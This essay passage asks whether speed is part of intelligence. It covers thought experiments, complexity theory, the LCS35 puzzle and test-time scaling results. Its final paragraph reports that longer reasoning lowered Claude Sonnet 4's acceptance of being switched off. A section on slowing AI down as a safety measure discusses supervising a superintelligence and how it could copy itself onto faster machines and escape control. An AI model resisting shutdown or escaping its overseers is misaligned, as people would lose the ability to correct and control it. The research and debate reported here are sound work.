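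The project later built a prototype. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concluded that its results did not rule out a universal test, but suggested that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". This criticism applies to the prototype as a whole, and not necessarily to its use of time.

### Fast dogs and slow Einsteins

The best-known thought experiment on the subject comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asked in *Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand subjective years. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours. Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed.

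Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like a human's but faster, though such a mind could still be powerful. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape. Three weeks for the jailers would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner.

The sped-up dog shows that speed is not enough for intelligence. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* gives a simpler example, in which a supercomputer searches the negative numbers for the solution to x + 2 = 5 and never finds it, while a pocket calculator that counts up from zero finds it on the fourth try. Speed could still be part of intelligence, because something can be necessary without being sufficient. A fast dog would also be better at anything it already understood, such as catching a ball.

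It is less clear that a sped-up human would be stuck in the way a sped-up dog would. Unlike a dog, a person can follow written instructions. With enough paper, a person can carry out any program step by step, as Searle does in his Chinese room thought experiment, and could in principle work through the program of a much cleverer mind. A sped-up person would still have to find that program, and might fail. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

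*AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, imagines slowing the chemistry of Albert Einstein's brain so that the theory of relativity takes him 40 years instead of ten. The theory would be the same, which supports the first view. But colleagues speaking 150 words a minute would seem to him to speak 600, and he would miss much of what they said. If the slowing started in 1905, he would finish in 1945, at the age of 66. If it started at birth, by the age of 26 he would have done only as much thinking as a child of six and a half, too little to develop the theory. Over a limited lifetime, a mind that learns slowly ends up knowing less, so a difference in speed becomes a difference in quality.

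Dennett's slow twin would need about two months for a sentence that takes a person five seconds. A human-level mind that needed a century for each sentence would be some 600 times slower still, and something like it could exist. If Searle ran Llama 3 70B by hand in his room, at one multiplication or addition per second, each token would take him about 4,400 years. Nine hundred people working at that rate, without sleep and with perfect coordination, could produce a 20-token sentence in a century.

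On Legg and Hutter's measure, this mind is exactly as intelligent as a fast one running the same program. Vinge seems to agree, since he allowed that someone might build a "human equivalent" on weak hardware if they accepted that it would be "literally slow". Dennett would say that it isn't practically intelligent in this world, but would be in a sufficiently slow one. Both descriptions are accurate. Its proof of a theorem would be as good as any other, because mathematics doesn't change in the meantime, but if someone asked it for directions, the road would be gone before it answered. It also couldn't learn much from experience, since every correction would be about a world that no longer existed.

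So the disagreement is partly about words, since nobody in it denies that the slow mind computes the same function or that it would fail in a conversation. The effect on learning is more than a matter of words, however. After missing enough experience, the slow mind would know less than the fast one, so they would no longer differ only in speed.

### Making an AI safer by slowing it down

If speed and quality are separate, it might be possible to keep an AI's quality while reducing its power. *Slowed ASI*, an earlier post by the author of the StarCraft experiment described below, proposes exactly this for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It turns Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence into a product:

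total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

Developers could then raise a system's quality while lowering its speed by at least as much, and people would have time to check its work. The post suggests using materials that can never compute quickly, such as DNA, enzymes or oscillating chemical reactions, because someone could turn the clock on a slowed ordinary chip back up. Training might have to start on fast hardware before the system moved to slow hardware.

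The post also connects the idea to iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which many copies of a weaker, trusted AI help to oversee a stronger one. Yudkowsky doubted that the group would stay as trustworthy as its members. The post would use a fast, weaker supervisor instead of many copies to oversee a slow, stronger system.

Measuring intelligence as speed multiplied by quality is hard to reconcile with Vinge's example of a sped-up dog's mind. By that measure, a dog's mind with a thousandth of the quality of a human one would equal a human mind if it ran a thousand times faster. The product might be a fair rough measure of how much work a system gets done, provided that every system in the comparison can do the work at all, but it is a poor measure of which problems a system can solve.

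One reader replied to the post that slowing an AI on standard computers would be easier than using exotic hardware. Exotic hardware would make it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere, but the system could still write a version of itself for ordinary machines. The same reader doubted that ideas that require starting over with a safer kind of AI would be useful while progress is so fast. The author worried that even old computers might not be slow enough if better algorithms one day let them run a capable model.

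The paper then tested how slowness affects a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, playing the strategy game StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent. In earlier research, where the game paused while the model thought, the model had won 11 of 20 games against a fairly strong opponent. When the game kept running, the model won none. The next test used the easiest opponent and added delays to the model's usual response time of about six seconds. The model won all ten games at normal speed, seven when it took four times as long to respond, and none when it took six times as long.

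A commenter on *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* objected that the slowed model played worse than it needed to because nobody had trained it to play slowly. A player that expected to be slow would rely on automatic defences and long-term planning. Experiments like this could therefore make slowed systems look less capable, and so safer, than they are. The author replied that models which reason at length might work out the right strategy for themselves. If they can, slowing them down is a less reliable safety measure.

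The author also concedes that slow hardware alone would not control a superintelligence, which would eventually find a way onto faster machines. The delay might still let weaker minds supervise it, depending on how large the gap in quality is. Extra time lets a supervisor check every step of a plan that is simply long, but it doesn't help a supervisor who is as far below the AI as Vinge's dog is below a person. The author admits this possibility too, and neither the thought experiments nor ten games of StarCraft per setting can show at what point extra time stops helping.

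### One model at two speeds

Comparing the standard and fast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest thing to a controlled experiment with a much more capable model. Cerebras ran both on GDPval at the same medium reasoning setting in the same software, and the fast version finished 5.6 times sooner with no reported loss of quality. This result is expected under the first view of intelligence, but it is weak evidence because the tasks were quality-matched.

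If token generation became a full 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that it had taken 88% of the original time. It would take only about 35% of the much shorter fast run, so most of the user's wait would now come from other work, such as running software tools. Doubling token speed again would make the whole job only about 1.2 times faster, because that other work takes the remaining 65% of the time.

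Cerebras's other test, on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, cannot isolate the effect of speed because it compares two different models. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol generates tokens 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5, according to Cerebras, but finished the exam only seven times faster. If both models spent nearly all their time generating tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol must have generated about 1.6 times as many. Differences in delays outside token generation could explain the gap equally well.

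None of this contradicts the second view, because GDPval tasks stay the same however long the model takes to answer. OpenAI recommends the fast version for work where delay matters, such as diagnosing a system failure during an outage or helping a shopper decide what to buy. The two versions, like Dennett's twins, differ in speed. They would score the same on GDPval, but the fast one would be more useful to a customer whose system is failing.

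### How evaluations treat time

Most benchmark scores leave out speed, as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does, though usually not for philosophical reasons. A score on Humanity's Last Exam is the share of questions a model answers correctly, whether the model takes 11 hours or 78. Developers may publish speed and cost separately, but these rarely affect the main score.

One prominent measure does use units of time, and people often misread it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve to each system's results, which has the form

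P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the system's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the human task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may finish them in five minutes or in two days.

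Human time serves here as a measure of difficulty, much as program length does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Running a model 14 times faster would leave its horizon unchanged, unless the slower version was hitting the evaluators' time limit. But if all of METR's human testers had worked at a quarter of their speed, like the imaginary Einstein, every model's horizon would be four times as long. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for machines. Multiplying a thousand pairs of large numbers takes a person days, but any computer can do it almost instantly.

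In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a scale based on how long people have to do a task. A system is a "t-AGI" if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who have time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in images, a one-hour AGI at exams and short articles, and a one-month AGI at projects such as writing a large piece of software. Ngo also suggested a version that compares the system with a group of experts working together for time t.

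Ngo's definition limits the expert's time but not the machine's. He deliberately set aside how long the AI runs and how many copies it uses, because he expected that the main obstacle would usually be doing a task at all, and that a system that could do it would need little of the world's computing power. That is reasonable for a language model that writes faster than any typist. Read literally, though, the definition would let a mind that takes a century per sentence qualify as a one-month AGI if its sentences were good enough. To exclude it, the definition would also need a time limit for the machine. The same system might then be a one-month AGI when it has a day to work but only a one-hour AGI when it has a minute.

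## Problems that need steps in sequence

Extra processors speed up a job only when some of its steps don't depend on one another. If every step needs the result of the one before it, only running each step faster will shorten the job. Such problems are the strongest argument that hardware speed limits what a machine can solve by a given time.

### Work and depth

Two numbers describe how well a method can use extra processors. Its work, C, is the total number of steps. Its depth, D, is the number of steps in its longest chain of dependent steps, and a problem's serial depth is the smallest D that any method achieves. If p processors each complete one step at a time, the number of time steps n satisfies

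D ≤ n ≤ C/p + D

The lower limit holds because no processor can start a step before the step it depends on has finished. The upper limit comes from sorting the steps into D stages, so that each step depends only on steps in earlier stages. The processors can complete a stage of k steps in at most k/p + 1 rounds, where the extra 1 allows for a last round that leaves some processors idle. Adding up the rounds for all D stages gives at most C/p + D.

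Suppose two problems each need a billion steps (C = 10⁹), and a machine has a million processors (p = 10⁶) that each take a nanosecond per step, so C/p is 1,000. If the first problem has a depth of 1,000, the machine needs between 1,000 and 2,000 time steps to solve it. If the second has a depth of a billion, the machine needs a billion time steps, and all but one of its processors are idle.

| Machine | Depth 10³ | Depth 10⁹ |
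|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 second | 1 second |
| A million processors | 1 to 2 microseconds | 1 second |
| One processor, with steps ten times faster | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Even with unlimited processors, the speedup cannot exceed C/D. This is Amdahl's limit again, with D/C as the share of the job that extra processors cannot speed up. The bound overstates the speedup parallel machines can achieve, because it ignores the time processors spend exchanging results.

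### Problems that parallelise well

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast these numbers grow with the size of the problem, now written n. A problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is in the smaller class NC if multiple processors can solve it in a number of time steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, and the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For a million items, log n is about 20, so (log n)³ is only about 8,000. Sorting a list and multiplying matrices are both in NC.

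Some problems parallelise even though the obvious method is serial. One example is bipartite matching, the task of pairing off n men and n women given a list of who is willing to date whom. The textbook method builds up the pairs gradually and often has to rearrange earlier ones. Researchers found fast parallel methods in the 1980s, but these relied on random choices and could occasionally fail (Aaronson 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). In June 2026, five computer scientists posted a proof that a parallel method can work without randomness. The question had been open for about four decades, so the lack of a known parallel method for a problem is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

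The best candidates for inherently serial problems are *P-complete*. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel method for solving it would provide one for every other problem in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a diagram of logic gates, given its inputs. Any program that runs for a limited time can be turned into such a diagram by drawing the computer's circuitry once for every clock cycle and connecting each copy to the next. A fast parallel method for evaluating every circuit would therefore also be a fast parallel way to run all those programs.

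Most experts believe that P-complete problems have no fast parallel methods, but nobody has proved it. A proof would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

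Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks a proof that P and NP differ may be close, because AI systems have started to prove lower bounds that had seemed hopeless. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI showed that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations, and that no method can do substantially better. That result limits the total work but not the depth, which is tiny for matrix multiplication. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), from October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from an OpenAI model, and P versus NC is not among them.

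### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers have neglected this distinction. Researchers usually report a model's computation as a single number, which doesn't show how much of it happened in sequence. The hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, requires more serial steps, and that more parallel computation is not enough.

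Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many of the blanks independently, so several players could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra players speed up only the easy ones.

Their further claim that no algorithm can shortcut the hard puzzle is too strong. With ten blanks left, there are about 3.5 billion ways to fill them, so 3.5 billion processors could each check one and finish almost at once. With 50 blanks, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Parallel hardware can often replace a chain of reasoning in this way, but the number of processors needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

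Another example is Rule 110, a system in which each row of black and white cells determines the row below it. A new cell is black if the cell directly above it or the one above and to its right is black, unless those two and the one above and to its left are all black. This simple system can imitate any computer program encoded in its first row. Predicting a cell's colour N rows down is P-complete.

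Liu and colleagues conclude that a computer has to work out every row in turn, but P-completeness doesn't quite imply that. A cell's colour ten rows later depends on only 21 cells, so a table of 2²¹ entries, about two million, would let a computer jump ten rows at a time. A table for jumping 100 rows would need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ entries, so the chain can be shortened only somewhat.

They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a problem is probably inherently serial if it looks like a long chain of simple steps, each depending on the last. Rule 90 is a counterexample. Under this rule, a new cell is black if exactly one of the two neighbours of the cell above it is black. A cell's colour 1,024 rows later depends in the same way on just two cells, 1,024 places to the left and right, so a computer can skip the rows in between. Nobody could tell from watching the two systems run that Rule 90 has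 this shortcut and the other probably has no similar one.

The argument extends to physics. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an imaginary computer made of billiard balls. A ball on a given path represents a 1, an empty path represents a 0, and collisions act as logic gates. Anyone who could always predict quickly where the balls would end up could predict the output of any program just as quickly. Liu and colleagues apply this to AI models that generate video. A model that keeps track of every object can compute the next frame in one short step. If some balls roll out of view and the model stops tracking them, it has to work through every collision since they were last visible.

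### What one pass through a model can do

A transformer, the design behind most language models, has the same number of layers however long the question is. All the tokens go through each layer together, so a longer question adds parallel work but no depth. Liu and colleagues build on earlier proofs that one pass through such a model with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve at any size, if its width grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

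Liu and colleagues therefore call such models "provably incapable" of solving serial problems in general. The proof shows only that one pass stays within TC⁰. The claim also requires that serial problems lie outside TC⁰, which rests on the same unproved belief as before.

Step-by-step reasoning lets a model perform more computations in sequence than one pass allows. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. When the model chooses a token, a result from the top layer returns to the bottom, and the next pass can build on it. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 800,000 layer computations in sequence instead of 80. The model has to write something useful, though, because the chosen token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom.

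Language models take more serial steps than a task requires. Suppose a model works out 1,000 rows of Rule 110, each 100 cells wide, and writes one cell per token. It takes 100,000 serial steps, whereas a machine that updated all the cells in a row at once would take 1,000. A language model is therefore slow on a task partly because the task has steps that must be done in sequence and partly because the model writes one token at a time.

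Extra depth can help in small networks too. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which neural networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the second had over a hundred times as many connections between its layers.

### Diffusion models

The main new theorem in the paper is about diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images and video. A diffusion model starts with random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Although these passes run in sequence, Liu and colleagues proved that adding more of them does not provide unlimited serial depth. If a single pass of the network stays within TC⁰ and the output has a fixed size, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many passes.

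The proof uses an earlier result about how quickly the passes converge. With T passes, the error is at most proportional to d/T, where d measures how many dimensions the output varies in. If d stays constant as questions get longer, some fixed number of passes comes close enough to the result of infinitely many. Since each pass goes through a network of fixed depth, the total depth is also fixed.

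Measurements are consistent with this. In studies that Liu and colleagues collected, image quality stopped improving at about 300 passes, and a text diffusion model did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

The theorem does not apply when d grows, as it might if the output were a long text that included its own working. The theorem also assumes a well-trained network. On each pass, the network estimates the clean output, so when a question has a single correct answer, a perfectly trained network would have to produce that answer on the first pass, from pure noise. For such questions, the theorem covers models that could have answered in one pass anyway. Real networks are imperfect, and their later passes may do some useful serial computation.

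### Worst cases and approximate answers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are about worst cases. A parallel method can handle most of the cases people meet in practice even if the problem is inherently serial in general. Each step of a school mathematics problem may use the result of the last, but any computer can easily work through a chain of five steps.

An approximate answer may also be good enough. Predicting the path of every molecule in a room would take an impossibly long calculation, while a few averages are enough to predict the air pressure. But Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems in which finding even a nearly optimal choice requires serial computation.

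Many of the hardest known problems are limited by the total amount of computation they need, not by how many steps must happen in sequence. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking one group means looking at 44,850 pairs, and a computer could look at them all at once. In principle it could also check every group at once, but three billion users form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of 300. Faster steps or any realistic number of processors would barely help with a search that large, but a better method would.

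### Adding serial depth inside the model

Besides writing tokens, a model can gain depth by running the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Another option is a recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Each update depends on the memory's previous contents, so the network's depth grows with the length of its input.

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested this with short computer programs that could jump forwards but never backwards. Whether a given instruction runs depends on the results of earlier instructions, so a model has to trace the program in order. Transformers and Mamba, which both process their input in parallel, failed as the programs became deeper. A single-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, handled considerably deeper programs. The networks had a similar problem in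 a maze, where they had to keep track of a position while some of the moves were hidden.

Keiblinger thinks the same weakness will affect AI agents that work on computers for long periods. An agent sees only part of the system at any moment, and its commands can change files not on the screen. Written notes can store some of this information, but he argues that the agent must still interpret a long series of observations correctly whenever it acts. His prediction rests on theory and small tests, which are weaker evidence than observed failures of real agents would be.

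His own model uses a transformer to read each screen and LSTMs to carry information from one screen to the next. He trained it on editing sessions reconstructed from the history of software projects. With the model's size fixed, training on longer sequences steadily improved its predictions.

The extra depth makes training slower. A transformer can learn from every token of a text at once, because the whole text is available from the start. A recurrent network has to process the text in order, so doubling the text's length doubles the time it takes. Keiblinger argues that no design can avoid this trade-off, because a model that can process every step at once cannot also make each step depend on the result of the last. In his experiments, training runs with longer sequences eventually overtook those with shorter ones despite the delay. If recurrent designs spread, the time per step will limit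 how quickly developers can train models as well as how quickly the models answer.

### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He intended it to take 35 years to solve. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides the result by a fixed number n and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the remainder, for about 80 trillion squarings in all. With n = 77, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. The 25 is the remainder when 16 squared, or 256, is divided by 77. The puzzle's actual n has about 2,048 binary digits.

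Each squaring needs the result of the previous one. According to Schmeh (2019), nobody knows how to do the calculation in parallel. In *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, Rivest (2019) made the point by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

Rivest had a shortcut because he made n by multiplying two primes that he kept secret. For n = 77, the primes are 7 and 11, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Anyone who knows this can replace an enormous exponent with one below 60. In the real puzzle, the same shortcut reduces 80 trillion squarings to about 2,100.

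Anyone else would have to find the primes to use the shortcut. That takes a vast amount of work, but many machines can share most of it, so the chain can in principle be avoided by working in parallel. Finding the primes is still infeasible for numbers this large. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit encryption keys, which are built from primes in the same way, but that 2,048-bit keys are still secure.

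Two solvers worked through the steps in sequence. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, used one core of an ordinary Intel processor and finished on April 15, 2019. This took him three years and three months by Rivest's account, or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. A team called Cryptophage used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange for a particular task, and finished on May 10 after two months.

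These times mean that Fabrot's processor completed about 780,000 squarings per second, at 1.3 microseconds each, and the FPGA completed about 15 million, at 66 nanoseconds each. The FPGA was roughly 20 times faster without having a faster clock. Fabrot's model of processor runs at 3.4 billion cycles per second, so each squaring took about 4,400 cycles. FPGAs typically run at a few hundred million cycles per second. At 200 million, a squaring would have taken only about 13 cycles.

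The FPGA was faster because much of the work inside each squaring can be done in parallel. An ordinary core multiplies numbers of at most 64 bits, so it has to break a 2,048-bit number into pieces and perform hundreds of small multiplications, mostly one after another. An FPGA can do them all at once. The next obstacle is carrying, because each digit can't be settled until the carry from the one before is known. Adding 1 to 9,999, for example, changes every digit in sequence.

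Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* describes a solution for 1,024-bit numbers, based on a multiplier by Erdinç Öztürk, who also designed Cryptophage's squaring algorithm. The circuit splits the number into 64 pieces of 16 bits and gives each piece a spare bit to hold a carry. The carry then has to travel only to the next piece.

Rivest told MIT CSAIL that nobody had found a way to avoid the 80 trillion squarings, but that the time each one took had fallen much further than he had predicted. He then set a new puzzle, which should last until at least 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

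Some cryptographers now use similar chains of squarings as a clock, to prove that a certain amount of time has passed. *About VDFs*, by Supranational, a company in the Cryptophage team, suggests that such a clock is safe if no attacker can run it more than about ten times faster than the public. By that standard, the clock would already be unsafe if the public relied on ordinary PCs.

### What remains of the clock-speed claim

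Solving LCS35 within a year would have required an average of 0.39 microseconds or less per squaring. Fabrot's processor needed 1.3 microseconds, so it would have missed the deadline, and so would a million such processors working together. One FPGA would have finished ten months early. Slow hardware therefore limits what a machine can solve by a given time. If a problem has depth D and each dependent step takes time τ, no number of processors can solve it in less than Dτ.

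Clock speed is a poor guide to τ, both for the FPGA and for language models, and total computing power is a worse one. The claim holds only if it is stated in terms of time per dependent step, and only for problems with a long chain of such steps and no known shortcut.

Nobody knows how many difficult intellectual problems need their steps done in sequence. A mathematician looking for a proof can try several approaches at once, though each may still require a long series of dependent steps. A clever idea can also reduce the number of steps. Knowing the two primes shortens LCS35 so much that a machine taking 66 seconds per squaring, a billion times slower than the FPGA, would solve it in about 39 hours.

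## How extra thinking time improves answers

A faster machine can give the same answer sooner, or it can use the time saved to generate more thinking tokens and perhaps give a better answer. In the second case, how much speed improves quality depends on how much the extra tokens help.

A model that takes τ seconds per token can write T/τ tokens in T seconds. In one minute, GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore write about 3,200 tokens at 54 tokens per second, or 45,000 at 750. The faster speed gives 14 times as many tokens, or 3.8 doublings.

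Suppose the model scores 50% on a test with 3,200 tokens per question. If every doubling of tokens adds five points, the fast version scores 69%. If the first doubling adds five points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it scores 59%, and more speed could never take it past 60%. If tokens beyond 3,200 don't help, it still scores 50%. All three cases are hypothetical. In practice, each doubling often adds a steady amount at first and eventually adds nothing.

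### Measured curves

Snell and colleagues (2024) found that letting a model think for longer can improve its answers more than making it larger, according to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The same year, OpenAI's o1 popularized "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) explains that DeepSeek's training rewarded correct final answers and ignored the working. That was enough for the model to learn to write intermediate steps, identify its mistakes and backtrack.

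Many current models let the user choose how much they think. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at each of its five effort settings on an index that combines several tests.

| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |

Going from low to high takes 2.6 times as long and adds 12 points, or almost nine per doubling of time. Going from high to max takes 2.4 times as long but adds two points, or less than two per doubling.

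The value of faster hardware depends on how long the user can wait. Astra's Ultrafast version can output tokens eight times faster. If whole tasks sped up as much, max effort would take 2.4 minutes, less than low effort takes now, and a user who can wait just over three minutes per task would get a score of 57 instead of 43. An overall speedup of 6.2 times would be enough, but under Amdahl's law even that isn't possible if tools take up much of the time. A user who can wait eight minutes already gets 55 and would gain only two points.

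Other measurements show similar diminishing returns. The blogger Dubach reports that GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 88 hours to complete a full set of tests at high effort and 150 at xhigh, where it scores two points higher. In Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), which compares models on finance and law questions, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 52.1% at low effort to 55.4% at xhigh, and GPT-6.2 Sol from 37.0% to 40.2%, each for about four times the cost. If cost is roughly proportional to token use, that is about 1.6 points per doubling of tokens. Noeri sells a rival product, so it has an interest in showing that its competitors gain little from extra spending.

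As computation increases, accuracy levels off sooner on easy tasks. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levelled off early on school mathematics but climbed more steeply with computation on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Each data point is a different model, however, so the results are only indirect evidence of what one model gains by thinking longer.

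Extra thinking time helps less with factual questions, since a model that never learned an obscure person's birthday, for example, can't deduce it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that some thinking can be better than none on such questions, but that thinking longer doesn't reliably help.

Agents, which use tools to work through a task, also stop benefiting from extra time at some point. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains, telling each agent to keep working whenever it tried to stop. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Individual tasks flipped between right and wrong as the agents worked longer, so some of the extra work replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

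### One long attempt or many short ones

Fourteen slow copies of a model write as many tokens in a minute as one copy running fourteen times faster. Fast hardware is therefore needed to get a better answer by a deadline only if one long attempt is better than fourteen short ones.

| Method | Total tokens | Wait at 54 tokens per second | Wait at 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 45,000 tokens | 45,000 | 14 minutes | 1 minute |
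| Fourteen attempts of 3,200 tokens | 44,800 | 1 minute | 4 seconds |

The parallel method also needs a way to choose among the attempts. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a program can recognise a right answer, as it can with a computer-checked proof. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of fourteen attempts will succeed 96% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 1.4%, and the model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. Parallel attempts therefore work well for problems the model sometimes solves in one attempt, but require far more computation for the rest. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once the easy problems run out, solving each new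 one often takes exponentially more computation.

Without a checker, the usual method is to make several attempts and take the most common answer. Voting works well if 40% of attempts are right and the wrong ones all differ. If 30% are right and 45% make the same mistake, more attempts only make that mistake more likely to win. Copies of one model are quite likely to share mistakes. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* guesses that ten fast copies, with an eleventh to pick the best answer, could match a model about ten times larger, but it also warns that redundant attempts ruin this kind of scaling.

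In experiments, one long chain of reasoning mostly does better than voting over short attempts when each step builds on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on tasks that require carrying out many steps correctly. It compared step-by-step reasoning with voting over direct answers, using enough samples at each turn to match the number of tokens. Voting helped slightly, but far less than step-by-step reasoning, and it didn't match a larger model that answered directly. Earlier research had found voting highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions. A likely reason for the difference is that a short attempt at a mathematics problem can sometimes find the right approach, whereas a model that has to keep track of a long calculation must work through the steps.

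In *UniT* (2026), revising one image in four successive steps gave about the same quality as picking the best of ten independent images. Revision used 40% of the computation, but if every image takes equally long to make, the user waits four times as long as when the ten are made in parallel. The comparison leaves out the work of judging the images. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a similar result from Sharma and Chopra for text, in which voting over answers produced in sequence could beat voting over independent ones at equal computation.

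Developers also use parallel work just to save time. Raschka describes an Ultra mode for GPT-5.6 that applies about as much effort as Max but uses four subagents to finish faster. Giving every question the same number of parallel attempts is wasteful, because the model would have answered many of them correctly the first time. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes this problem from *overthinking*, in which a model spends too long on a single attempt.

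### When longer reasoning does harm

Too much reasoning can make a model's answers less accurate as well as slower. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one, the user has an apple and an orange, and the model has to say how many fruits the user has. The answer is always two, but up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or snippets of Python code, appear between the opening facts and the final question.

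Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% on questions with distracting probabilities and about 80% on those with distracting code. In its working, it considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by them, and it improved with longer reasoning on the code questions when the researchers set the reasoning budget. But it did badly on trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. For example, one question was how many rooms there are, given that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday. Adding distractions raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

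Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Giving it a few examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this.

The most dramatic result is harder to interpret. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% when the model chose its own reasoning length. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. A model that goes wrong early may well keep writing because it is confused, so the long answers could be worse without their length being the cause. R1's accuracy didn't show this decline when the researchers asked it for different amounts of reasoning. Claude Opus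 4's results are better evidence of harm, because its accuracy fell in both experiments.

Extra reasoning can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. When the researchers asked models how they felt about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it 60% of the time with the least reasoning and 47% with the most. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%.

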